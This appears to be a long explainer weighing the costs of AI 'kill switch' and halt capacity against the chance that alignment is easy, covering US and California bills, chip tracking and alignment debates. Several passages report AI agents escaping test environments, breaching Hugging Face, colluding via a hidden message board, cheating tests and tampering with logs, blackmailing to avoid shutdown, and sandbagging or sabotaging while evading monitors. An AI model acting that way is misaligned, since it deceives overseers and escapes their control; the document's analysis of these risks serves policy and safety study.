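# What the capacity to halt AI development would cost if alignment proves easy

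## What is halting capacity, and what is it meant to insure against?

Halting capacity is the combination of legal powers, monitoring and hardware that would let someone order a halt to the training of more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems and enforce it. A halt can also cover the use of existing systems, but it need not. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow while the public went on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. American politicians took up the idea of halting capacity in 2026, mostly under the name "kill switch", after a run of incidents in which AI agents (systems that carry out tasks without step-by-step supervision) escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computers.

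Proponents of halting capacity want insurance against a failure of alignment. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Those situations pose most of the difficulty, because developers shape a modern system's behaviour through training rather than writing it rule by rule, and then test it in the situations they can think of. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the breach began in an internal test of hacking skill. People disagree about what such an episode means. The Indian Express (2026) reports that Gary McGraw, a security researcher, blames a badly engineered test enclosure. In the same article Evan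 Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent.

The disagreement rests on two possible futures. In an easy world, ordinary research and engineering are enough to align very capable AI. In a hard world, they are not enough in time, though the problem may still be solvable. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) think that a solution may take decades of work, whereas dangerous systems could arrive in the 2020s. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley that regards extinction as a likely result of the present course.) A halt would give researchers the additional years they need. An optimist who expects the easy world might still pay for the means to halt as a hedge, in case that expectation turns out wrong.

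Most plans for a halt rely on controlling compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, which comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. Barnett and Scher give several reasons why governments can control it: large collections of chips are detectable, advanced training needs many chips, chips are easy to count, and the supply chain is highly concentrated. This control may weaken, because better algorithms reduce the number of chips that a dangerous system needs and more countries may learn to make their own.

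### Three levels of capacity

The phrase "kill switch" covers arrangements that differ in who can order a stop, what the order applies to, and how much monitoring they require before a stop is ordered. Their costs differ just as widely, so it helps to distinguish three levels: a developer's own ability to stop its systems, a government's power to order a stop, and an international regime that tracks chips and verifies a halt.

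Developers say they already have some ability of this kind. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the BBC in September 2026 that most AI laboratories have ways to shut down their systems, The Indian Express reported. He thought society might eventually want rules to make such mechanisms compulsory, and he left the technical requirements, verification and enforcement to the policy debate. His remarks do not settle how well the mechanisms would work against a system that resisted them. But keeping a developer's switch ready costs outsiders almost nothing, because the firm pays for the engineering and nobody has to track chips or inspect a competitor.

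A developer can stop training a model as well as stop its use, but competition leaves it little incentive to do either. By Rodriguez's account, OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026 after its new model Astra proved extremely good at hacking. The venture capitalist David Sacks argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, being at the frontier, need nobody's permission to slow down. Rodriguez answers that the first company to pause loses ground, since a month's pause gives its rivals an extra month of work. She expects the gap to widen once AI systems can do all AI research, because a rival's systems could then do several months' worth of research during the pause. OpenAI allowed for this pressure in 2025, when it changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

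A government's power to order a stop is meant to halt AI development when developers' own incentives do not. The clearest American example is the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it (Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026).

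According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would apply to systems that take more than $100 million worth of compute to develop, at American cloud prices. The operator would also have to offer the system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. Officials could issue an order if, for example, a system sabotaged an instruction to shut down or hid its actions from monitors, or if its unintended conduct caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The order would have to be proportionate to the danger. Officials might first tell the company to limit access or reduce the system's computing power, and would require a full shutdown only if milder steps were not enough. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials would then check compliance through audits, operational data or on-site inspections. A company that defied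 an emergency order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast.

This power to switch off products falls well short of a power to halt AI development. It covers only systems that a company already offers to others, and an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, so it is unclear whether the bill would cover the event that prompted it. The bill is even less likely to cover a training run that has not yet harmed anyone.

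The FRONTIER Act, a broader bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, comes closer. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model's development, deployment or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could be used for a halt, at least inside the United States. The same survey covers a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal safety agency existed. Because that bill would order a halt now, an optimist's objections to it are stronger.

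Two other bills often listed with these would do less. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in advanced models but let the companies decide whether to use it. Kennedy tried to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but Senator Rand Paul blocked him. Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology first, and that an open-ended mandate could cover search engines and medical software (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). Representative Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill of the same name on 24 September. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, includes no shutdown power as outlined in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal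 standards body, work out how organisations can find, identify and control AI agents.

None of these bills had become law by the start of December 2026. The Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu, newly elected to House Democrats' fourth-ranking post, wanted it passed before the session ended. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and take control in January. President Trump, who in September called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", can still veto what they pass.

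In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to maintain a full-shutdown capability. On 18 September 2026 he reopened the question with an executive order that gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes in the law. The order did not itself require a kill switch, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*. On 18 November Newsom presented the result, which would let the state order an immediate shutdown if a company refuses to contain a system that has gone awry, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

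UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* lists the proposed limits on this power. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk that humans lose control. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could challenge it in court. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes a separate recommendation that would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. This cap most resembles a halt because it would restrict development as well as use. The recommendations will not be binding unless the legislature acts. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said that he will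 move quickly to put "real shutdown authority into law".

An international regime is far more demanding than anything in these bills. MIRI's version is the "Off Switch", which Barnett and Scher define as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure with which a legitimate authority could stop all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, for decades if necessary. The authority might be the American government, the United Nations Security Council or a coalition of states; they leave the choice open. They picture a halt in stages. Governments would first deal with any immediate threat, such as an AI system that had copied itself out of its developer's control. A pause of months to years would follow, perhaps only in the United States at first, and then a moratorium lasting years or longer. To hold other countries to the moratorium, governments would need to know where AI chips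 are and what they are running. Barnett and Scher concede that it may be difficult to tell dangerous computing from harmless computing, since the same machines do both.

The Off Switch in their agenda is more a research programme than a design. The agenda lists about 400 questions, and they say that plans for an Off Switch lack a concrete goal. Some of the parts are already appearing for other reasons. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. Nvidia was responding to pressure over export controls on sales to China, not preparing for a halt. But a government that wanted to verify a halt would also first have to find the chips.

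### Why build it before anyone has decided to halt

Barnett and Scher want a halt but acknowledge that the political will for one does not exist. Their main request is therefore smaller: that humanity preserve the option to halt. Building an Off Switch does not commit anyone to using it. It also does not require agreement about how dangerous AI is, and they hope for support from people who think extinction is far-fetched.

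The reason to build halting capacity early is mostly that it takes a long time to put in place. A legislature might grant emergency powers within days of a disaster, but in that time it could not produce an inventory of the world's AI chips, a treaty with China, or inspectors whom both sides trust. Waiting also makes the work harder. If powerful models spread freely, training comes to need fewer chips, or more countries make their own chips, there will be more places to watch and fewer points of control. Barnett and Scher ask what level of spread would make an Off Switch infeasible. They also worry about points of no return, since a halt may achieve nothing once humans have lost control of a system.

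This argument from lead times supports early work on verification and chip tracking, which are slow to build. It gives less support to enacting broad shutdown powers years ahead, because a government could add those at short notice. The slow components are also the intrusive ones, so hedging early means accepting intrusive measures.

In June 2026, Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* argued for having the option to slow down. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an actual slowdown. He proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards among democracies, and cooperation with rivals including China. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed with him. An option to slow down is a more modest proposal than MIRI's Off Switch, but it has the same problem, because companies or states that want to slow down together each need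 a way to know that the others have done so. Critics doubt the companies' motives. Sacks said he would support a slowdown if the unreleased models were genuinely frightening, but told the companies to stop pretending that their reasons were purely altruistic.

Halting capacity may have some value even if alignment proves easy. Barnett and Scher expect the same monitoring and powers of restriction to help against terrorism and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Alignment does not remove those dangers, because an aligned system pursues what its user intends, and some users intend harm. If their argument holds, any estimate of halting capacity's net cost when alignment is easy has to subtract this benefit. The size of that benefit is unclear, because narrower measures might catch the same criminals at a lower cost.

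Proponents do not present the capacity as free. Barnett and Scher compare four courses that the world might take and rate the main risks of each:

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

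In the US National Project, the American government races to build advanced AI and to control everyone else's. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement. Under Threat of Sabotage, states hold one another back by threatening to wreck each other's AI projects. "Bad lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. Alongside the ratings, Barnett and Scher list three drawbacks of their favoured course: it is difficult to implement, is not a complete strategy, and slows the arrival of AI's benefits.

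The ratings are the unquantified judgement of two advocates, and they assume something close to a hard world. An optimist would dispute the "High" for loss of control under Light-Touch. If it were "Low", the Off Switch would still have the advantage on misuse and war, but it would tie with the present arrangement on lock-in and bring slower benefits. The two options would then be much closer than the table suggests. The first row also rates the switch and the halt together, although they have different drawbacks. Slower benefits come largely from halting, while the switch could create a risk of lock-in even if it were never used.

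### The objection, and two kinds of cost

Optimists about alignment object that halting capacity has drawbacks even if alignment proves easy. Monitoring compute could give an authoritarian government a new means of control. Restrictions may outlast the danger they were adopted to address. A halt would delay any benefits of more capable AI for medicine, science and the economy. And a state that restrains its own developers may lose ground to rivals that do not. Barnett and Scher accept that an Off Switch would carry some risk of authoritarian abuse, but think that careful design and multilateral enforcement can reduce it.

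Halting capacity has a standing cost, which is incurred whether or not a halt is ever ordered, and a cost of use, which is incurred only if one is. This makes it more like a sprinkler system than a fire insurance policy, where making a claim costs little beyond the annual premium. Suppose a hotel spends $2,000 a year maintaining its sprinklers, which is the standing cost. If they run, the water ruins $100,000 worth of carpets and furniture, which is the cost of use. The owner gladly accepts that damage in a real fire, but if a faulty sensor sets off the sprinklers, the owner suffers it without any benefit. Similarly, a needless halt is one that a government orders in a world where alignment is easy and the halt prevents no catastrophe.

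If the chance of a false alarm is 1 per cent a year, the sprinklers cost the hotel an average of $3,000 in a year without a fire ($2,000 in upkeep plus 1 per cent of $100,000). If they would save $2 million in a fire, net of water damage, they are worth having once the yearly chance of fire exceeds about 0.15 per cent. The corresponding figure for halting capacity is the break-even probability, which is the probability of a hard world at which the capacity is just worth its costs. Nobody can estimate the numbers for AI nearly as confidently, but the same reasoning applies. For an optimist to reject the capacity, thinking a hard world unlikely is not enough, since sprinklers can be worth having even though most hotels never burn down. The optimist has to argue that the costs are high relative to the losses a halt would prevent, or that a halt would not prevent them.

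The chance of a false alarm deserves as much attention as the damage it would do. For a halt, that chance depends on officials, the evidence they must produce and who can overrule them, rather than on a sensor as with a sprinkler, which is why the conditions in the California proposal matter. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that false alarms could be costly and leave open how to balance them against missed dangers. A more immediate worry for business users is that a shutdown could disrupt their work overnight, as Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. He adds that a switch could do economic harm if officials trigger it too aggressively or without clear standards. He also thinks the right safeguards could make firms more willing to invest in AI, which would offset some of the standing cost.

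Of the optimists' four costs, delayed benefits come mainly from using the capacity to halt. The danger of repression comes mainly from maintaining that capacity, as does the danger that controls outlast their reason, though a halt could outlast its reason too. Both using and maintaining it can lose ground to rivals, since a halt stops work outright, while inspections and reporting duties may slow it a little all the time. The level of capacity matters at least as much. A developer's own switch costs little to maintain and needs no public surveillance. A shutdown power like the one in the Kill Switch Act adds reporting, audits and a legal authority that some later government will inherit. An Off Switch would require states to monitor chips around the world, even when nobody orders a halt.

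## What would count as alignment proving easy, and could anyone tell?

If alignment proved easy, developers would still sometimes release systems that cheat on tasks, misread instructions or fall for manipulation. Alignment would count as easy because good behaviour learned in training mostly carries over to new situations, testing exposes the remaining faults early enough for engineers to fix them one by one, and no system deceives its overseers on a large scale. If one did, nobody could trust the tests that engineers rely on to find faults.

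In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of how hard alignment could be. At the easy end, aligning AI is like building a steam engine. In the middle it is like the Apollo programme, and at the hard end it is like settling P versus NP, a mathematical question that has been open for half a century. Hubinger thinks that if developers only have to train away misbehaviour they can readily detect, the problem is at the easy end and they will probably cope. He sees little evidence so far that rules out Apollo-level difficulty.

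Whether alignment counts as easy depends on the deadline as well as the task. An Apollo-sized problem may well be easy if developers have twenty years to solve it, but probably not if they have three. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. Effort matters too. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could bring the existential risk from misalignment down to 7 per cent, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026). If he is right, alignment will prove easy in some worlds partly because people feared it would be hard and put more effort into it.

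### The optimists' case

Much of the argument for expecting alignment to be easy comes from Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher who wrote *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) for a debate that Scott Alexander reviews in *Pause For Thought* (2023). Belrose observes that engineers rarely get a complex system right on the first attempt. They need to see how it behaves, then choose and apply a correction before a fault does serious harm. She thinks AI developers are unusually well placed to do this, and that a pause would set them back by confining their experiments to weaker models. Before 2020, researchers had no general-purpose systems to study, so they worked mostly on theory, and in her view much of that theory misled them.

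Belrose's confidence rests largely on what she calls the white-box argument. Parents cannot read or rewrite the connections in a child's brain, so they rely on praise, punishment and example, and most children still turn out reasonably decent. Developers have far more access to a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, because they can inspect and change every number that determines its behaviour. The standard training method, gradient descent, repeatedly makes small changes to all of these numbers, calculated to improve the system's performance. Belrose argues that a secret plan to kill people is very unlikely to survive this process, because the plan would not improve the system's ratings from people and gradient descent tends to settle on the simplest arrangement that performs well.

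For support, she points to biology, where the brain's innate reward system is simple enough for genes to encode yet reliably produces empathy and parental feeling. She also distinguishes alignment from robustness. If a user talks a model into giving harmful advice, that shows the model is gullible, as a loyal human assistant might be, not that it has goals of its own.

Belrose argues that a pause could make alignment harder even if it would otherwise have been easy. She expects AI to improve gradually, which would let developers use well-tested systems to help align slightly stronger ones. A pause could disrupt that sequence. Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a given sum would buy doubled about every two and a half years. If that continued during a pause in training, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. Developers could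 use all of it at once when the pause ended, and the resulting jump in capability would leave little time to find and correct faults. She also predicts that a pause limited to some Western countries would push research underground or towards countries with looser rules, and that enforcing a global one would risk permanent tyranny.

Later in 2023, Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1 per cent in their essay *AI is easy to control*. Steven Byrnes discusses the estimate in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) and is much more pessimistic. Nate Soares of MIRI objects in *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* (2023) that having a network's numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research into what they mean is slow.

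The argument about gradient descent also has a gap, because gradient descent responds only to performance in training. As Hubinger points out, a system with some other goal that behaves impeccably during training scores the same as a sincere one, so its results create no pressure to change the goal. Belrose can reply that pretence is a more complicated solution than sincerity and that training favours simplicity, but this reply depends largely on how strongly training does so. In the 2023 debate she took the good behaviour of language models as a sign that alignment was going well. Byrnes and others answered that a deceptive system would behave just as nicely towards people with power over it, and Alexander records the question as unresolved.

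Optimists now have much more model behaviour to cite. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (2025) that models have become better at following developers' intentions even as developers trained them harder. In a test by Apollo Research, a simulated trading agent under pressure from colleagues traded on inside information. Garriga-Alonso thinks the agent was giving its managers what they had hinted they wanted. The behaviour almost disappeared when the researchers' instructions strongly discouraged it. He also cites an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave cut a model's rate of lying from 25 to 5 per cent by training it against a lie detector that reads its internal activity.

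Garriga-Alonso also answers the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He argues that models that weak would be unable to keep a takeover plan out of the reasoning they write down as they work, and nobody has found such a plan there. This is a good argument as long as people can read that reasoning and it reflects what the model is doing.

In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, describes how his view changed. He was nervous in early 2025 because leading models were cheating on programming tests and lying, and most would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. Anthropic measures such behaviour with automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to draw a model into misbehaving and another judges the result. Scores on these audits improved a great deal between May and November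 2025. Leike's team added some new training material to address blackmail and similar behaviour, and the rate fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and stayed there. Claude now does part of this work by carrying out audits and reading most of the transcripts. If alignment is easy, we should expect to see faults that automated tests expose and that don't return after a simple fix.

Leike adds that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can understand what their models produce. Similarly, at the start of 2024 Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from models that become misaligned just by learning to predict text, and he has since lowered it to between 1 and 5 per cent. But he had given 20 to 25 per cent to the danger from training systems to pursue long-term goals in the world, such as running a company profitably. That kind of training rewards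 gathering money and influence, and developers had done little of it when he wrote. So the good news had come mostly from the area that worried him least. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, was more reassured by the same period. Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from AI from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent.

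### How far the 2026 record separates the two worlds

Anthropic's own risk assessments are among the most reassuring evidence of 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which reports the model's safety tests, rated the alignment risk very low, though higher than for earlier Sonnet models. A month later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gave the same rating to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5.

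These ratings apply to particular models under particular safeguards. When Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", it relied partly on internal monitoring and partly on a belief that the model was not deceptive enough to invalidate the evidence. A model could get the same rating even if alignment were hard, as long as it was not yet very capable. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) that Anthropic considers the risk higher than it was before Claude Mythos Preview, a model from earlier in the year. He concludes that capabilities are improving faster than alignment. The higher risk does not mean that newer models have worse goals, since a more capable model can do more damage with the same goals.

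The tests themselves are open to question. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026) argues that some of the card's reassurances go further than its evidence supports, though it does not claim that the model is unsafe. A model may, for example, behave better when it recognises a test. But when Leike's team removed training data that had made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to recognise tests, the model recognised them less often and behaved better. Leike thinks such awareness explains only a small part of the improvement, but he does not vouch for other companies' models.

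The Hugging Face breach is evidence against alignment being easy. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' behaviour to training runs in May and June, when agents that were supposed to work alone found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Training also reinforced some of their attempts to get around the limits of their tasks. In July OpenAI gave agents a hacking test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks shared discoveries on an improvised message board and searched other companies' systems for answers. Some wrote in their reasoning that this was arguably unauthorised, but carried on.

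Much of this could happen in a world where alignment is easy. OpenAI was running the tests with reduced safeguards, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) claims that the guardrails on its released products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". OpenAI could also identify causes it can work on, including a habit of seeking high scores by unintended means and a failure to give up on impossible tasks.

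Other details fit less well with alignment being easy. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on six days they spent at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. According to Greenblatt, within four hours the agents had found a general way to cheat on the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs. This was an attempt to deceive an overseer, even if only for a test score. The extra effort didn't raise their scores, because OpenAI's scoring system lacked the check they were trying to defeat.

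The first message appeared on 12 May, but OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July. One team had noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not understand what they meant, and the tests resumed. Better management might have prevented the breach, so the delay is weak evidence of how hard alignment is technically. But it weakens the optimists' assumption that people will act on faults once testing exposes them.

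The breach also makes it harder to rely on models not to collude. In March Barak wrote that the absence of very significant scheming or collusion between models was perhaps the most important good news in AI safety, because it lets developers use some models to monitor others. In July about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to collude in cheating, which is less serious than a monitoring model covering for the agents it watches.

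One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), called the breach "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* (2026), METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to establish what drove such behaviour and how it arose in training. A single breach could occur whether alignment is easy or hard, but these investigations would help to tell which is the case. If alignment is easy, the fault should become rare in later models once developers understand it, but if alignment is hard, the fault may return in other forms or become more difficult to see.

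OpenAI's next model gave some support to each expectation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model stayed within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. But Astra was also better at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught and could sometimes carry out sabotage undetected.

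The improvement is less convincing because visibility also fell. To the extent that the flags depend on reading Astra's reasoning, a lower count could mean that Astra misbehaves less or only that its misbehaviour is harder to see. OpenAI notes that the evasion came mostly from tests that instructed the model to evade, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Even so, the result weakens Garriga-Alonso's argument, which relies on people being able to read a model's plans. Some safety experts are more worried about future models, and told Fortune (2026) that Astra's looped Transformer design could become standard across the industry and eventually lead to models whose reasoning humans cannot read at all.

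A lasting improvement should also show up in Astra's successors. If one of them strayed outside its authorised scope in internal tests after OpenAI had reported progress on that fault, this would suggest that the earlier fix had not carried over, though one bad training run could also explain it. If OpenAI withheld the model, an optimist could say that the tests had worked, since they caught the fault before release.

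### False alarms and false reassurance

Officials deciding on a halt would have to infer from evidence of this sort whether alignment was hard or easy. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that it is hard. Suppose also that an alarm, meaning evidence worrying enough to bring about a halt, would sound in 80 per cent of worlds where alignment is hard and 20 per cent of worlds where it is easy. Of 100 possible worlds, alignment is hard in 10, and the alarm sounds in 8 of them. It also sounds in 18 of the 90 worlds where alignment is easy. So 18 of the 26 alarms, or about 69 per cent, are false.

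This is a fairly informative alarm, since it is four times as likely to sound in a hard world as in an easy one. Most of its warnings are false only because easy worlds are so much more common in the example. With a different starting estimate, the same alarm gives very different results:

| Initial chance of a hard world | Share of alarms that are false | Chance of a hard world if no alarm sounds |
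|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 69% | 2.7% |
| 30% | 37% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |

An optimist and a pessimist could therefore agree completely about how reliable the alarm is, and still disagree about whether to believe it. David Manheim, who took part in the 2023 debate, came away thinking that most of the disagreement was over predictions rather than values, Alexander reports. The predictions remain far apart. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), against Pope and Belrose's 1 per cent. (These are estimates of extinction rather than of a hard world, which people might survive.)

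An alarm with a 69 per cent chance of being false can still be worth acting on. In the example, the alarm raises the chance of a hard world from 10 to 31 per cent, and the hotel's sprinklers were worth having at a much lower chance of fire. Whether a halt is worthwhile at 31 per cent depends on how much harm it would prevent and what would be lost by halting.

The figures of 80 and 20 per cent are invented, and the events of 2026 do not supply better ones. Estimating them would require knowing how often a breach like the one at Hugging Face happens when alignment is hard and when it is easy, and we have only one world to observe. Someone who puts the chance that alignment is hard at 10 per cent should raise it to about 18 per cent after such a breach if they think the breach is twice as likely in a hard world, and should leave it unchanged if they think the breach is equally likely in both.

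Officials could wait for a second warning before ordering a halt. If the two warnings were independent and equally reliable, the share of alarms that were false would fall from 69 to 36 per cent, but officials would miss 36 per cent of the cases in which alignment is hard, up from 20 per cent. Warnings from the same few companies, using similar models and tests, are rarely independent.

The same uncertainty makes it difficult to declare the danger over. If no alarm sounds, the chance of a hard world falls from 10 to 2.7 per cent, which is reassuring but far from proof. Declaring the danger over is more difficult once an alarm has sounded and a halt has begun. Suppose officials then order a safety review that systems would pass in 90 per cent of easy worlds and 60 per cent of hard ones. A pass would lower the chance of a hard world from 31 to about 23 per cent, still more than twice the original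 estimate.

A pass rate as high as 60 per cent is plausible in worlds where alignment is hard. Developers train away the misbehaviour they can measure, so measured behaviour tends to improve whether alignment is easy or hard, and a deceptive system would try to pass. Leike expects that once people cannot follow what models do, improving their alignment will feel like raising a score on a test that researchers can neither inspect nor fully trust. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted "a fairly ambiguous situation", in which people would have to gamble on deploying superhuman AI or block it without knowing whether they needed to.

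A better test would help more than a longer wait. Hubinger sees some hope in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, because a model that has learned to act well in tests may not be able to hide what it is computing. He also favours deliberately building misaligned models so that researchers can check whether their methods catch known faults. If such work cut the pass rate when alignment is hard from 60 to 10 per cent, a pass after an alarm would lower the chance that alignment is hard to about 5 per cent, giving officials a much stronger case for lifting the halt.

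## What does it take to build halting capacity and keep it ready?

Much of the technology for halting AI development still needs work. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list 35 measures that a halt could use and grade the technological readiness of each. They grade 15 as high, meaning that no technological hurdle remains, 12 as medium, meaning that real-world use would take significant effort, and 8 as low, meaning that no working prototype exists.

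They sort the measures into six groups but do not allocate the costs, so the last column below is an inference from who would have to do the work or go without something.

| Component | What it observes or controls | Measures graded high / medium / low | Who bears most of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location | Where AI chips are and who holds them | 3 / 1 / 1 | Chip sellers and data-centre owners, who keep records and admit inspectors; governments, which employ the inspectors |
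| Chip manufacturing | Chip factories, their equipment and materials, and what they make | 2 / 2 / 1 | Chip makers and their suppliers |
| Compute monitoring | What the chips are running, and how much computation goes into a model | 2 / 3 / 3 | Data-centre operators, and customers who pay more or wait longer |
| Monitoring of developers | What models can do and how companies build and secure them | 4 / 2 / 1 | Developers, and governments that fund evaluators |
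| Limits on the spread of models | Who can obtain a model or the methods behind it | 2 / 2 / 2 | Developers, who pay for security; outsiders, who lose access to open models |
| Oversight of research | What researchers are working on, and where | 2 / 2 / 0 | Researchers and their employers |

The grades cover only technology. Espionage and tracking key researchers are both graded "high", though most democracies would find either harder to accept than a register of chips. No measure in the research group is graded low, because watching people requires no new technology.

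A halt would need only some of the 35 measures. Barnett and colleagues compare five plans, each of which depends on a different selection. All five require substantial control over compute, and most rely on some measures that are still at low readiness.

### Finding the chips and controlling their supply

Tracking can begin with sales records, since manufacturers and distributors know where they shipped their chips. Inspectors can then visit data centres and count the chips. Barnett and colleagues give both steps a high grade. They give a medium grade to gathering the chips into a small number of registered data centres, which would simplify the count, and a low grade to chips that securely report their own location. Nvidia's new location checks for some overseas cloud providers may speed up this work, but a halt would need checks that work even when the owner is trying to hide the chips.

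Chip factories are easier to find. About 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips come from one company, TSMC, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). TSMC depends on a Dutch firm, ASML, the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Shipping one of these machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concludes that this concentration means stopping production would take "fairly minimal monitoring" of a few key suppliers.

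That is probably right for a complete stop. Barnett and colleagues give a high grade to verifying that a factory has shut down, because satellite images and electricity use would reveal whether it was running. But they give only a medium grade to inspecting a working factory to make sure it produces permitted designs in permitted numbers. The same industry makes chips for phones and cars, so a government that wants to spare those products has to carry out the harder inspection.

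### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors could easily check that every AI chip was switched off, but most plans would stop only training and let inference (running finished models) continue. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes the simplest rule of this kind, an option to make companies use all their compute for inference.

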